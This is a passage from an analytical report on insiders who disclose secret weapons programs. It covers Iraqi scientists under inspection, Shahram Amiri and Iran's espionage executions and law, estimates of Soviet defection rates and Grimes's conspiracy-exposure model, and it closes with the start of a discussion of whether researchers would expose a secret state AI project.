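Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a refusal should have counted. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that Iraq is hiding weapons and that it has destroyed them. Under threat, a scientist refuses a private interview 95 per cent of the time if the weapons exist and 90 per cent of the time if they do not. After one refusal, the probability that Iraq is hiding weapons is:

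(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The estimated probability that the weapons exist has moved from 50 per cent to 51. Now suppose that scientists and their families are safe. If there are no weapons, most scientists would be glad to say so, and perhaps 10 per cent would refuse to talk. If the weapons exist, half would refuse, out of loyalty or guilt. A refusal would then raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 83. Protection therefore encourages scientists to speak and also makes a refusal stronger evidence that the weapons exist.

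About 40 of UNMOVIC's 54 requests produced no private interview. A single instruction from Baghdad could explain nearly all of these refusals, and the scientists did tend to change their minds when it suited the government. If they had one cause, the 40 refusals deserve little more weight than one. An analyst who treated them as independent would repeat the same small update 40 times and reach an estimate of about 90 per cent.

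The intimidation was somewhat better evidence, since a government with nothing to hide has less reason to frighten its scientists. Iraq did have something to hide, including the parts in Obeidi's garden. It also feared defections and had ordinary military secrets to protect. The intimidation made it more likely that Iraq was concealing something, but it was much weaker evidence that Iraq was hiding a stockpile.

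Scientists who did talk under threat would deny that weapons existed, whether or not the denial was true. Scarlett had recommended interviews as a way to find gaps in "Iraq's cover story", and anyone who assumed there was a cover story would take even a truthful denial as part of it. In June 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the regime had cast doubt on the credibility of all the interviews (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003).

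Testimony that inspectors could check would have been more useful. In February 2003 Iraq named 83 people who it said had helped destroy its chemical weapons in 1991, and it later named others for biological weapons and missiles. Inspectors could have questioned these witnesses separately about dates, quantities and burial pits, then compared their answers with what was in the ground. At one site, excavations had already accounted for 128 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed. The inspectors had to leave before they could interview the people who had destroyed the anthrax.

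## Shahram Amiri and Iran's executions for nuclear spying

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear researcher, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. He flew home in July 2010 to a public welcome, and six years later Iran hanged him as an American spy. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has executed at least two more nuclear specialists, both accused of spying for Israel, and has toughened its espionage law.

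Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and says its program is only for energy. An insider who revealed secret work on a bomb would therefore be exposing a broken promise. But Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists, which lets Iranian authorities present anyone who talks about the program as an accomplice in the killings.

### Three videos and a flight home

Amiri worked for a university affiliated with Iran's defence ministry. He vanished in May or June 2009 while on a pilgrimage, and for a year the US government said nothing publicly about where he was. WBUR's *'Abducted' Nuclear Scientist Returns To Iran* (2010) describes three videos that then appeared within about a month. In the first, apparently made in an internet café in Arizona, he said American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him. In the second, which was professionally produced, he said he was happily studying for a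 doctorate in the United States. In the third, he claimed to have escaped from American agents in Virginia and called the second video "a complete lie".

On 12 July 2010 Amiri walked into the office in Washington that handled Iran's affairs and asked to go home. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said he had come "of his own free will" and was free to leave. Three days later he landed in Tehran, where he embraced his seven-year-old son and gave reporters a victory sign. He told them that the Americans had tortured him, that Israeli agents had attended his interrogations, and that the CIA had offered him $50 million to stay.

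According to American officials, however, the CIA had paid more than $5 million into accounts Amiri controlled (Miller and Erdbrink, 2010, *U.S. Paid Iranian Nuclear Scientist $5 Million*). Officials also told The New York Times, whose article the Taipei Times reprinted, that he had been a CIA informant inside Iran for several years. If so, he was an agent who became a defector, like Chang.

The American account is more likely to be true. Sadjadpour (2010), an Iran analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that a man in CIA detention would have had trouble posting videos on YouTube. In a private email to Clinton on the evening of 12 July, her aide Jake Sullivan (2010) described a "gentleman" who had gone to his country's office because he was "unhappy with how much time it has taken to facilitate his departure". Sullivan did not name him, but the details fit Amiri, and the email suggests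 that the Americans were already arranging for him to leave. Iran's own courts also convicted Amiri of spying for the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the government's story that he was an innocent kidnap victim. None of this proves how he left Saudi Arabia, and nobody has established who made the second video.

### How much did he know?

American officials also gave conflicting accounts of Amiri's value. One told the Associated Press (AP), in a story carried by the Press Herald, that Amiri had supplied "significant, original information" that the CIA could verify independently. According to the Taipei Times reprint, Amiri described how a university in Tehran had become the program's secret headquarters. He was also a source for a 2007 assessment by American intelligence agencies, which found that Iran had stopped work on a nuclear weapon in 2003.

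Philip Giraldi, a former CIA officer, said his contacts considered Amiri "absolutely peripheral" to the program. In the account published by PBS (2010), he said Amiri was a radiation safety specialist who had given the CIA almost no information apart from gossip among scientists that Iran had no active weapons program. Global Issues' *Amiri Told CIA Iran Has No Nuclear Bomb Programme* (2010) cites an unnamed official who called Amiri a "low-level scientist" through whom the CIA had hoped to reach more senior people.

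Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Officials who had just lost a $5 million defector would want to show that the money had bought something, and Giraldi relied on unnamed contacts. A junior employee can know where an office is and who works there, so Amiri could have been useful without knowing much about weapons. If Giraldi was right about the gossip, Iran executed a man who had told the Americans that the country was not building a bomb.

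### Family and the promise of safety

The CIA got Chang's wife and children out of Taiwan before he left. Amiri's wife and son stayed in Iran, where Sadjadpour said the regime had put them under extreme pressure. An American official told Miller and Erdbrink that Amiri "just wanted to see his family" and had lied about his time in America to smooth his return. Amiri denied that his family had faced any problems and said they had been completely free and had received financial support from the Iranian government.

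The Iranian government controlled the money Amiri's family lived on. A state can pressure a defector abroad without arresting anyone, because he knows what it could do to his relatives and may never see them again unless he returns. Physics Today's *Iranian nuclear scientist executed* (2016) noted that nobody had determined whether Amiri returned willingly or because of threats to his family. The two explanations overlap, since a father can choose to go home because he fears what will happen if he stays away.

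The kidnapping story gave Amiri an excuse when he returned, and it spared the Iranian government from admitting that one of its scientists had defected. But once he was home and had nothing left to offer, he depended on the government to keep accepting the story. Former American intelligence officers told the AP that Iranian interrogators would probably question him for weeks or months and use what they learned to hunt for other spies. "We have his information, and the Iranians have him," an American official said, according to Siasat's *US Paid $5 MN to Iranian Nuclear Scientist*. Amiri could not take the CIA's money with him because American sanctions blocked the transfer.

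Iran detained Amiri after his return and never announced his conviction. *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist* (2016), by Iran Human Rights, a Norwegian-based group that tracks executions, dates the hanging to 3 August 2016. His mother, who had seen him the day before, told BBC Persian that he had been held in harsh conditions and denied a fair trial. The judiciary's spokesman, Gholamhossein Mohseni-Ejei, confirmed the execution only on 7 August, after the news had come out. According to AP's *Iran says it executed nuclear scientist in US spy mystery*, he said that Amiri gave the enemy "vital information", had a lawyer, and lost an appeal.

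It is unclear whether Iranian officials had promised Amiri that he would be safe. Hussein Kamel had such a promise when he returned to Iraq in 1996, but he was killed within days. No outside body enforces these promises. A government's main reason to keep one is that breaking it will discourage others from returning, and a secret trial weakens even that incentive.

A more recent case suggests that such promises still work. Ehsan Afrashteh, a cybersecurity specialist with no known role in a weapons program, was living in Turkey when his father negotiated his return with Iran's security services. Rights groups cited in The New Arab's *Iran hangs man on Israel spy charges, another over protests* say that the authorities assured him he could return safely, then arrested him on arrival. A judge sentenced him to death in June 2025. His father had a fatal heart attack when he heard the verdict,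 and Iran hanged Afrashteh on 13 May 2026. The family wanted him back, which may be why they trusted the deal despite what had happened to Amiri.

### Rouzbeh Vadi and Javad Naeimi

On 13 June 2025 Israel began 12 days of air strikes on Iran's generals, nuclear scientists and nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in. The Sun (Malaysia) said Iranian media had reported the deaths of at least a dozen nuclear scientists. Iranian authorities then sped up the espionage executions they had begun before the war.

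Rouzbeh Vadi, a 40-year-old reactor specialist at a research institute of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, was one of the few clear nuclear insiders among those executed. The authorities hanged him on 6 August 2025 without letting his family see him, according to *Iran executes nuclear expert Dr. Roozbeh Vadi for alleged collaboration with Mossad* (2025), a report by the human rights organisation Hengaw. The judiciary said he had given Mossad information about one of the scientists killed in June.

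The next day state television broadcast what it called Vadi's confession, which dealt mostly with nuclear plants. L'Orient Today's *Iranian executed for spying for Israel was a nuclear scientist* reported that he said he had sent information about Fordow and Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment sites, and that Mossad wanted to know about nuclear material entering and leaving two other plants. A voiceover said he had met Mossad officers five times in Vienna and been told to open a cryptocurrency account for his payments. The broadcaster also showed a 2012 conference paper he had written with two scientists whom Israel killed in June. The paper does not prove that he betrayed them, since it is unsurprising that nuclear researchers in one country would know each other.

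Iran Human Rights' *Rouzbeh Vadi and Mehdi Asgharzadeh Executed for Espionage and “ISIS Collaboration”* (2025) says that officers arrested Vadi 18 months before his execution, in about February 2024, so he had been in custody for about 16 months when the strikes began in June 2025. He could have passed on a colleague's name or address before his arrest, but he could not have told Israel where anyone was sleeping at the time of the strikes.

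Iran hanged Javad Naeimi, an engineer at Natanz, in Qom on 18 October 2025. Officials announced the execution without naming him, and Hengaw (2025) identified him four days later. The province's chief justice said that the man had contacted Israeli intelligence "for personal and professional reasons", met a Mossad officer and sent confidential information online, according to Iran Human Rights' *Javad Naeimi 12th Defendant Hanged for Israeli Espionage* (2025). "Professional reasons" could mean anything from a grudge over a promotion to an objection to the work. The published accusation did not link him to anyone's death.

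Mehdi Farid, executed on 22 April 2026, may have been another insider. According to Good Morning America, state media said only that he had worked for a "sensitive" state organisation.

Most of the other cases had little to do with exposing a secret program. Iran Human Rights' *Omid Behzad and Pourya Safvat Executed for Alleged Espionage for Israel* (2026) counts at least 13 people executed for spying for Israel in 2025, and at least 14 executed for espionage of all kinds in 2026 up to 3 August. Twelve of those 14 were executed after a second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. The authorities accused Behzad of using mapping software to send Mossad the coordinates of military sites, and Safvat of filming air defences from rooftops. Reuters' *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel’s Mossad, judiciary says* (2026) reported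 that Hossein Pedaran was hanged on 19 September for selling Mossad information about military sites in Isfahan province. According to Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026), the judiciary said that Israel had struck missile sites he identified and that he had handed over personal information about military staff.

Spying cases account for a small share of Iran's executions, which rights groups put at 1,639 or more in 2025, but the state publicises many of these cases with televised confessions.

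### A broader espionage law

Iran could already execute people for spying. An earlier law prescribed the most severe punishment for any intelligence cooperation with Israel, according to Iran Human Rights' *IHRNGO Warns of Execution of Defendants Accused of Espionage for Israel*. But the general rules on espionage named no particular countries and did not always make it punishable by death, as The New Arab's *Iran approves bill toughening penalty for spying for US, Israel* reports.

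Parliament passed a tougher law on 28 September 2025, and the government published it on 15 October. Iran Human Rights' *The “Law on Intensifying the Punishment for Espionage”* (2026) gives a full English translation. Article 1 imposes death and the confiscation of all assets for two kinds of conduct on behalf of Israel, the United States or any other state or group that Iran's Supreme National Security Council calls hostile:

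- "Operational action" means anything that could endanger the country's security, including acts capable of killing people or destroying property.
- "Intelligence activity" means collecting any information that could endanger the country's security.

An engineer who tells the CIA about a hidden laboratory therefore faces the same sentence as a man who guides a missile to a scientist's flat.

The law is less severe on people who go to the press. Under Article 4, sending information to foreign media in a way that harms national security carries fifth-degree imprisonment, or two to five years. The article applies only if no heavier penalty does, so a prosecutor can still charge the sender with spying. In wartime, courts can raise the sentence by up to three degrees, to between 15 and 25 years. Iran Human Rights wrote in August 2026 that sending footage to foreign media carries a mandatory death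 sentence, but its own translation of the law does not support such a broad claim.

Espionage cases go to special branches of the Revolutionary Courts, which try security offences, and the law caps legal deadlines in these cases at ten days. In March 2026 Mohseni-Ejei, who had confirmed Amiri's execution as spokesman and by then headed the judiciary, ordered courts to speed up cases involving Israel and the United States. Iran hanged Mojtaba Kian on 24 May, less than 50 days after his arrest.

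### What the confessions are worth

Rights groups say that interrogators extract confessions by torture. Iran Human Rights' *Ehsan Afrashteh Executed on Espionage Charges* (2026) reports that interrogators put a whiteboard in front of Afrashteh and made him repeat prewritten statements on camera for about two hours. The group's *Esmail Fekri Hanged for Israel Espionage After 2 Years on Death Row* cites an informed source who said that Fekri's trial lasted ten minutes and that he had no lawyer. The court convicted him of passing on nuclear, missile and naval secrets, although he had no government job. The group's *Babak Shahbazi 10th Israel Espionage Defendant Hanged in 5 Months* reports that the authorities refused to let another defendant use the lawyer his family had hired, or to show that lawyer the case file.

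Safvat confessed on film to giving a foreign television channel the coordinates of mosques and schools. Rudaw asked why anyone would need a spy to find locations that are freely available.

Relatives could challenge some of these accounts, but many are afraid to. Iran Human Rights' *Bahman Choobi 11th Man Hanged for Israel Espionage in 2025* says that officials often tell families that silence will help the prisoner, then execute him anyway. This resembles a false promise of safe return, except that the family is still in Iran when it has to decide whether to trust the state.

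Some of those executed may well have been Israeli agents. Israel found and killed a dozen scientists in a few days, probably with help from inside Iran. But the trials do not reliably distinguish agents from people who confessed under torture, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how many Iranian insiders have disclosed nuclear secrets.

### When a disclosure can also be a target list

Helping an enemy kill a scientist is morally very different from revealing a forbidden program, which may be an attempt to prevent a war. But both may involve handing over much the same information. Inspectors can use the location of a secret enrichment hall to request access, and an air force can use it to plan a bombing. The inspectors in Iraq needed the names of scientists to arrange interviews, and an assassin could use the same list.

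An insider may intend the information only for peaceful use, but cannot control what the recipient does with it or which allies see it. The Iranian government has good reason to fear that it will be used for violence, since attackers killed five of its nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. The government also gains politically from treating all disclosures as help to the enemy. Many Iranians who dislike the government, or doubt that the nuclear program is peaceful, would still condemn someone who helped Israel kill their compatriots.

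This makes disclosure harder for people with scruples. An engineer who objects to a bomb may be willing to risk prison but not his colleagues' lives. Each assassination makes that danger more real, so a government that kills scientists may discourage other scientists from telling it about their work. They may also be less willing to speak to inspectors if they suspect that the information will leak.

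The law could also push insiders towards foreign intelligence services. If a limited disclosure to the Americans carries the same death sentence as years of paid spying, an insider gains no legal protection by holding back. A spy agency can offer money, a passport and perhaps a way out of the country, as Mossad allegedly did for Vadi, while a newspaper can offer little more than anonymity. Amiri's execution evidently did not stop Israel from finding sources. Harsh punishment probably deters unpaid whistleblowers more than agents who already expect to be killed if caught.

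Iran's law does not mention the IAEA. A scientist who spoke to its inspectors in secret would risk a Revolutionary Court deciding that the inspectors were agents of a hostile government.

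## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares seven insiders and the Iraqi scientists whom inspectors tried to interview. It shows what they revealed, who received it, and what happened to them and to the program.

| Insider | What was new | Receiving party | Fate of the insider | Fate of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu (Israel, 1986) | Photographs and output figures; most Israelis already assumed the bomb existed | A British newspaper | Abduction, 18 years in prison, a travel ban that continues | Continued |
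| Chang (Taiwan, 1984–88) | Inside proof of what Washington largely suspected | The CIA | Safe in the United States | Closed within months |
| Pasechnik (Soviet Union, 1989) | Scale and purpose; the West had only fragments | British intelligence | Safe in Britain | Moscow denied it for over two years |
| Alibek (Russia, 1992) | An overview, and how the hosts had deceived inspectors | The US government | Safe in the United States | Russia had just admitted it |
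| Mirzayanov (Russia, 1991–92) | A new nerve agent, without its formula | The Russian press | About 40 days in prison | Undeclared; treaty lists changed in 2020 |
| Kamel (Iraq, 1995) | That the weapons were gone; his flight also forced out documents | UN inspectors | Killed after going home | Weapons already destroyed in 1991 |
| Iraqi scientists (2002–03) | Very little | UN inspectors | None left for an interview | No active program to stop |
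| Amiri (Iran, 2009–10) | Disputed | The CIA | Hanged after going home | No visible effect |

Five of the seven named insiders suffered retaliation, counting harm to relatives. Chang faced relatively mild retaliation, with an arrest warrant that nobody could serve and the harassment of his parents. Pasechnik and Alibek suffered no known retaliation. The two insiders killed by their governments, Kamel and Amiri, had both escaped abroad and then returned home.

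### Why some insiders escaped punishment

Early departure does not fully explain which insiders stayed safe. Chang, Pasechnik and Alibek all left before their governments knew what they had done, and they stayed safe. Vanunu also left before his government knew, but Mossad brought him back. Mirzayanov stayed in Moscow throughout his case and was free within weeks of his second arrest.

A head start helps an insider more when a foreign government is ready to take him in, but Vanunu had only a newspaper to help him. Even a host government's protection may not be enough. Amiri had protection and money from the CIA and still returned to Iran, because a host that respects the law cannot detain a defector to keep him safe.

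Amiri went back to Iran, where his wife and son were, while Chang, whose family was with him in Virginia, did not return. Family is a convincing explanation for that difference, but it fits Kamel less well. He went back to Iraq although his wife, children and brother were with him in Jordan. He was isolated there, and other relatives were still in Iraq.

Publicity helped Mirzayanov because governments whose money Russia wanted took up his case. It did much less for Vanunu, who was famous around the world but served his full 18-year sentence. It also came too late to prevent his abduction. Chang and Pasechnik kept out of the news, which probably made them safer.

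The weakness of the Soviet and Russian governments helped Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov. Iraq was also weak when Kamel returned, but he was killed within days. Iran sped up its executions for spying after it was bombed in 2025. A weak government has reason to treat an insider gently when it hopes for foreign help, and to punish one as a warning to others when it fears a coup or another air raid.

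Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations statistically, since five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways. Still, the three people who fared best all left in time, had a foreign government that wanted them, and never went back.

### Why only one program closed quickly

Taiwan and the Soviet Union had both signed treaties banning the weapons they were developing. Taiwan closed its nuclear program within months of Chang's escape, but the Soviet germ weapons program continued for more than two years after Pasechnik defected. A treaty gives other governments grounds to complain about a violation, but it does not make the offending country depend on them.

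American leverage is the better explanation in Taiwan's case, because Taiwan depended on the United States. But leverage only secures what a government chooses to ask for. Western governments had influence over Russia in 1994, and their pressure helped to get Mirzayanov out of prison, but they did not use it to get Novichok onto the treaty's lists. Washington also had leverage over Taiwan for a decade before it demanded that the reactor close.

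The Security Council had even more power over Iraq, through the oil embargo, and Kamel's defection exposed a mass of hidden documents. But Iraq had destroyed the weapons four years earlier, so the Council had little left to stop.

### A rule for when an insider speaks

A simple rule helps to compare these cases. An insider speaks when

q × B > r × L

Here q is the chance that the disclosure works, B is how much the insider values that result, r is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss retaliation would bring, including harm to the insider's family. All four are the insider's own guesses, usually based on poor information.

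B and L need a common unit, such as years of freedom. Suppose an engineer would give up ten years to see a program stopped (B = 10) and thinks a disclosure has a one in five chance of stopping it (q = 0.2). Then q × B is 2 years. If the penalty is 18 years in prison (L = 18), she speaks only if she thinks the risk of punishment is below 2 ÷ 18, or about 11 per cent. If the penalty is losing her job, which she counts as one year (L = 1), she speaks even if she is certain to lose it.

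The cases moved different terms:

- Vanunu's punishment raised r and L for everyone still working at Dimona. Whether q was high depends on what he wanted. He did inform the public, but he did not change the program.
- The CIA lowered r for Chang by getting him out before an arrest, and L by moving his wife and children. It also offered a high q, because Washington could force Taiwan to stop.
- Pasechnik and Alibek lowered r by leaving before they talked. The years of Soviet denials suggest that q was low for Pasechnik, at least in the short run.
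- The collapse of Mirzayanov's prosecution lowered r for other Russian scientists for a while. Long treason sentences have since pushed r and L back up, and the 28-year wait for the lists to change showed how low q could be for a true disclosure.
- Kamel's death raised L sharply because relatives died with him. It also showed that a pardon need not lower r.
- Resolution 1441 was an attempt to lower r for Iraqi scientists through private interviews, and L by taking families abroad. Baghdad kept r high by watching who talked. For a scientist who knew that the weapons were gone, q was also low, since many of the governments listening would not have believed it.
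- Amiri's execution raised L for other Iranians, and the espionage law of 2025 raised it again. Israel's killing of scientists lowers B for an insider who would feel responsible for the next one.

Because the rule compares two products, doubling q encourages an insider as much as halving r. Protecting insiders is therefore of little use if nobody can act on the information. Once the penalty is death, a government can raise L further only by threatening relatives, so it may gain more by watching its staff closely, which raises r.

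The rule leaves out rewards that do not depend on success. The CIA's payment to Amiri did not depend on Iran changing course, and Pasechnik only had to leave to escape work that troubled him. People like them may speak even when q is close to zero.

### Thirty whistleblowers, mostly American

For a comparison from outside weapons programs, Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and 73 per cent are American. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57 per cent) suffered retaliation, and because the record has gaps, as many as 20 (67 per cent) may have.

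That is close to the five in seven among the weapons insiders, but the harm was usually much smaller. The most common forms were harassment, in 27 to 37 per cent of cases, and unjust dismissal, in 20 to 30 per cent. Four people received death threats. Speaking out made little or no difference to the person's career in 23 to 40 per cent of cases, and helped it in 17 to 30 per cent. So the chance of retaliation, r, was similar for the two groups, but the loss, L, differed greatly. If a company whistleblower and a weapons insider both face a 60 per cent chance of retaliation, but the whistleblower stands to lose a year's worth of career and the insider 20 years of freedom, q × B has to exceed 0.6 for the whistleblower and 12 for the insider.

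The factors that had discouraged the 30 from speaking fit the rule quite well. Fear of retaliation, which covers r and L, was a factor in 43 to 83 per cent of cases. Doubt that anyone would act on the report, which is a low q, was a factor in 40 to 83 per cent. These ranges are wide because the sources often do not show whether a factor was present. Among the clear cases, both figures are about seven in ten. Social pressure, which belongs in L, was about as common, at 47 to 77 per cent. At least 87 per cent had a moral motive, though a third or more also seem to have held a grudge.

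Beri and Baker also found that at least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The weapons insiders generally took much longer. Mirzayanov had worked on weapons for decades, and Pasechnik began planning his escape only in 1988. Half of the 30 reported first to someone inside their organisation, though at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. In a covert program, insiders who complain internally draw the attention of the security staff.

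The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only tips that succeeded, because failed tips and decisions to stay silent rarely become public. It also favours famous cases. Retaliation attracts news coverage, and sources who are never identified seldom get onto a list, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower. But an employer that defeats an accusation keeps its power to punish, so whistleblowers who failed may have fared worse. With only 30 cases, sampling error alone would allow a rate anywhere from about 39 to 81 per cent.

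The seven weapons insiders are an even smaller group, and they too are known because their cases became public. Neither set can show how many people knew of wrongdoing and kept quiet, because that requires counting the people who could have spoken.

### How often do insiders speak?

The Soviet germ weapons program is the best place to attempt such a count, because it was huge, ran for years, and left several estimates of its size. In round numbers, Biopreparat, the civilian front organisation, had 30,000 staff for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected. A person-year is one person working in the program for one year, so the staff worked 450,000 person-years and produced one top-level defection:

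1 ÷ 450,000 ≈ 2.2 per million person-years

The underlying rate of defection cannot be estimated precisely from a single case. If everyone has the same small chance of defecting each year, independently of everyone else, and the rate is λ, the chance that nobody defects in T person-years is e^(−λT). At a rate above 8.2 per million person-years, the chance of waiting at least 450,000 person-years for a defection would be less than 2.5 per cent. At a rate below 0.06 per million, the chance of a defection as early as Pasechnik's would also be less than 2.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 0.06 to 8 per million, a more than hundredfold range.

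Better staffing figures change the central estimate only slightly. Alibek told Congress in his testimony, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998), that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees as Biopreparat's first deputy director, and that the whole program involved more than 60,000 people. *Issues in Science and Technology* cites him for a higher Biopreparat total of 40,000, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. Leitenberg and Zilinskas put the whole program at 65,000.

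The choice of whom to count matters far more. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 staff had "F" clearance, which let them know officially that the weapons were for attack. If that clearance was as rare throughout Biopreparat, about 230 people held it.

| People counted | Number | Person-years in 15 years | Defections per million person-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 65,000 | 975,000 | 1.0 | 0.03–3.8 |
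| Biopreparat | 32,000 | 480,000 | 2.1 | 0.05–7.7 |
| Biopreparat's scientists and engineers | 9,000 | 135,000 | 7.4 | 0.19–27 |
| Holders of "F" clearance | 230 | 3,400 | 290 | 7–1,100 |

These figures assume a constant workforce, but Biopreparat had almost no staff when it began in the mid-1970s. If its staff grew steadily to 32,000, it accumulated only half as many person-years, and its rate doubles to about 4 per million. Two to four per million person-years is probably the best central estimate, but it is extremely uncertain. At 2.1 per million, a program of Biopreparat's size would have a 28 per cent chance of a defection like Pasechnik's within five years, with an interval from under 1 per cent to 71 per cent.

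Including later defectors raises the estimate to roughly 5 per million, because Alibek and another man from Pasechnik's institute had also left by 1992, making three defections in about 18 years. By then the Soviet state had collapsed and r had fallen sharply, so the higher figure is a poor guide to defections under a stable government.

Mirzayanov's case provides a second rough estimate. His institute had about 3,500 staff and had worked on the new nerve agents for about 20 years when he published his first article. That is about one disclosure in 70,000 person-years, or 14 per million. His colleagues Zheleznyakov and Uglev then spoke out within about 18 months. Insiders evidently influence one another, so treating them as independent makes these intervals too narrow.

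American spying cases give a similar figure. Herbig's *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. *Government security clearances continue to drop, backlogs remain*, by the American watchdog group POGO, put the number of people with clearances at slightly over 4 million in 2016. If 4 million people had held clearances throughout those 69 years, the rate would be about 0.8 per million per year. The number of clearances has varied a lot, and most clearance holders knew of no illegal program, so the agreement may be partly luck.

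### Grimes's estimate and its critics

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, reached a figure of about 4 per million per year while trying to show that a faked moon landing, for example, could not have stayed secret. His formula gives the chance that a secret shared by N people comes out within t years, where p is the yearly chance that any one of them gives it away:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

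Grimes estimated p, the chance per year that any one insider would expose the secret, from three American scandals. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each came out. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, with 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy, gave 4.1 per million. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis, gave 4.2, with 6,700 staff and 25 years. Bad forensic science at the FBI, with 500 staff and six years, gave 245, 60 times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the lowest of the three to favour the conspirators. His method gives about 1.5 per million for Biopreparat, so by this measure the Soviet organisation kept its secret nearly three times as well as the NSA.

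In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objected that three cases are far too few and that the staff numbers were guesses. The PRISM figure counts the NSA's entire workforce, including janitors. He also found an error in the calculus. One of Grimes's graphs shows the chance that a secret has come out rising and then falling as the conspirators die off, but an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol pointed out that the statistician David Cox had published models in 1972 for risks that change over time.

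*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) fixes this error with a revised formula that adds up the risk over time. The error never affected Grimes's estimates of p, because he had assumed constant staff numbers in all three scandals. The original formula has another flaw. It treats a yearly probability as a rate but, unlike a rate, a probability cannot exceed one, so the formula never predicts a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than three years, however many people share the secret. The 2021 version works in weeks and predicts that a plot among 886,640 drug company employees would reach that chance in 45 weeks, compared with about three years under the earlier formula. The flaw makes little difference for an organisation as small as Biopreparat.

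The more damaging criticism, made by Hagen (2022) in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is that Grimes sampled only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many others have not. Grimes conceded that this might make his rate too high but thought his other cautious assumptions outweighed it. The Biopreparat estimate has the same problem, since it includes the program only because people exposed it. If another program of the same size and length had never come to light, counting it would halve the rate.

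Hagen also doubted that every leak exposes a conspiracy, since people often ignore or disbelieve confessions. The weapons cases support him. Hardly anyone noticed Mirzayanov's first article, and Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons did not stop the invasion. Insiders therefore leak secrets more often than their leaks expose a conspiracy.

### Who is missing from the count

None of these rates include agents who are never caught. Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015) that wartime security caught no spies at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Investigators later identified three: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall. Anyone calculating a rate in 1948 would have counted none of them. The government never charged Hall, and his spying became public only two years before he died. British and American intelligence may also have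 had sources inside the Soviet germ program whose names are still secret, which would make the true rate higher.

Careless talk is much more common than deliberate disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that investigators on the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, and about 100 of suspected espionage. Even if the project had employed its peak workforce of about 130,000 for three years, the rate would be about 3,800 leaks per million person-years, over a thousand times the Biopreparat rate. Most of the leaks were inadvertent. In one case, investigators traced sermons about the power of uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. Such leaks could help an intelligence agency that was already looking, but few would tell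 it much about a program's purpose.

Insiders who wanted to speak but did not dare also go uncounted. In terms of the rule, the Biopreparat rate includes only people for whom q × B exceeded r × L under the KGB's supervision and who also got a chance to travel. Anywhere from none to a thousand others may have been close to speaking. Safer channels or a more responsive receiving party could raise the rate a great deal.

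Access also varied within the program. Zilinskas noted that the testimony of defectors and other former staff covers only the ostensibly civilian side, and that by 2016 none of the officers who had run the program had spoken about it except to deny it or its purpose. The military institutes had about 15,000 staff, according to Issues in Science and Technology. At Biopreparat's rate, they would be expected to produce about half a defection in 15 years, so the staff's silence does not prove that soldiers are more loyal or more frightened.

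A rate from one program can be applied to another, including an AI project, only if both count the same kind of people. The rate of two per million covers all employees, including cleaners and drivers. Applying it to only the few hundred people who know a program's real purpose would make disclosure look almost impossible, while applying the rate of 290 per million for cleared staff to a whole workforce would make it look almost certain.

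## Whether insiders would expose a state AI program

Suppose that several governments agree to limit AI development and one of them secretly trains a model beyond the limit. Its researchers would probably have more qualms than most weapons scientists had, and better evidence to hand over. But the government might need fewer researchers, and it could watch them more closely than the KGB watched Pasechnik.

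### Researchers who fear the technology

Pasechnik reached the West only when his superiors let him travel abroad. Many leading AI researchers have already studied or worked abroad and have former colleagues at rival companies. They would know whom to contact, and that person could vouch for them.

That advantage may be shrinking. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Bloomberg report, many of China's best AI specialists became prominent after ChatGPT appeared, mostly at Chinese companies. A state project would also probably screen out people with foreign ties. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats the many Chinese nationals in American labs as a security problem,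 because Beijing uses people with family or financial links to China as sources.

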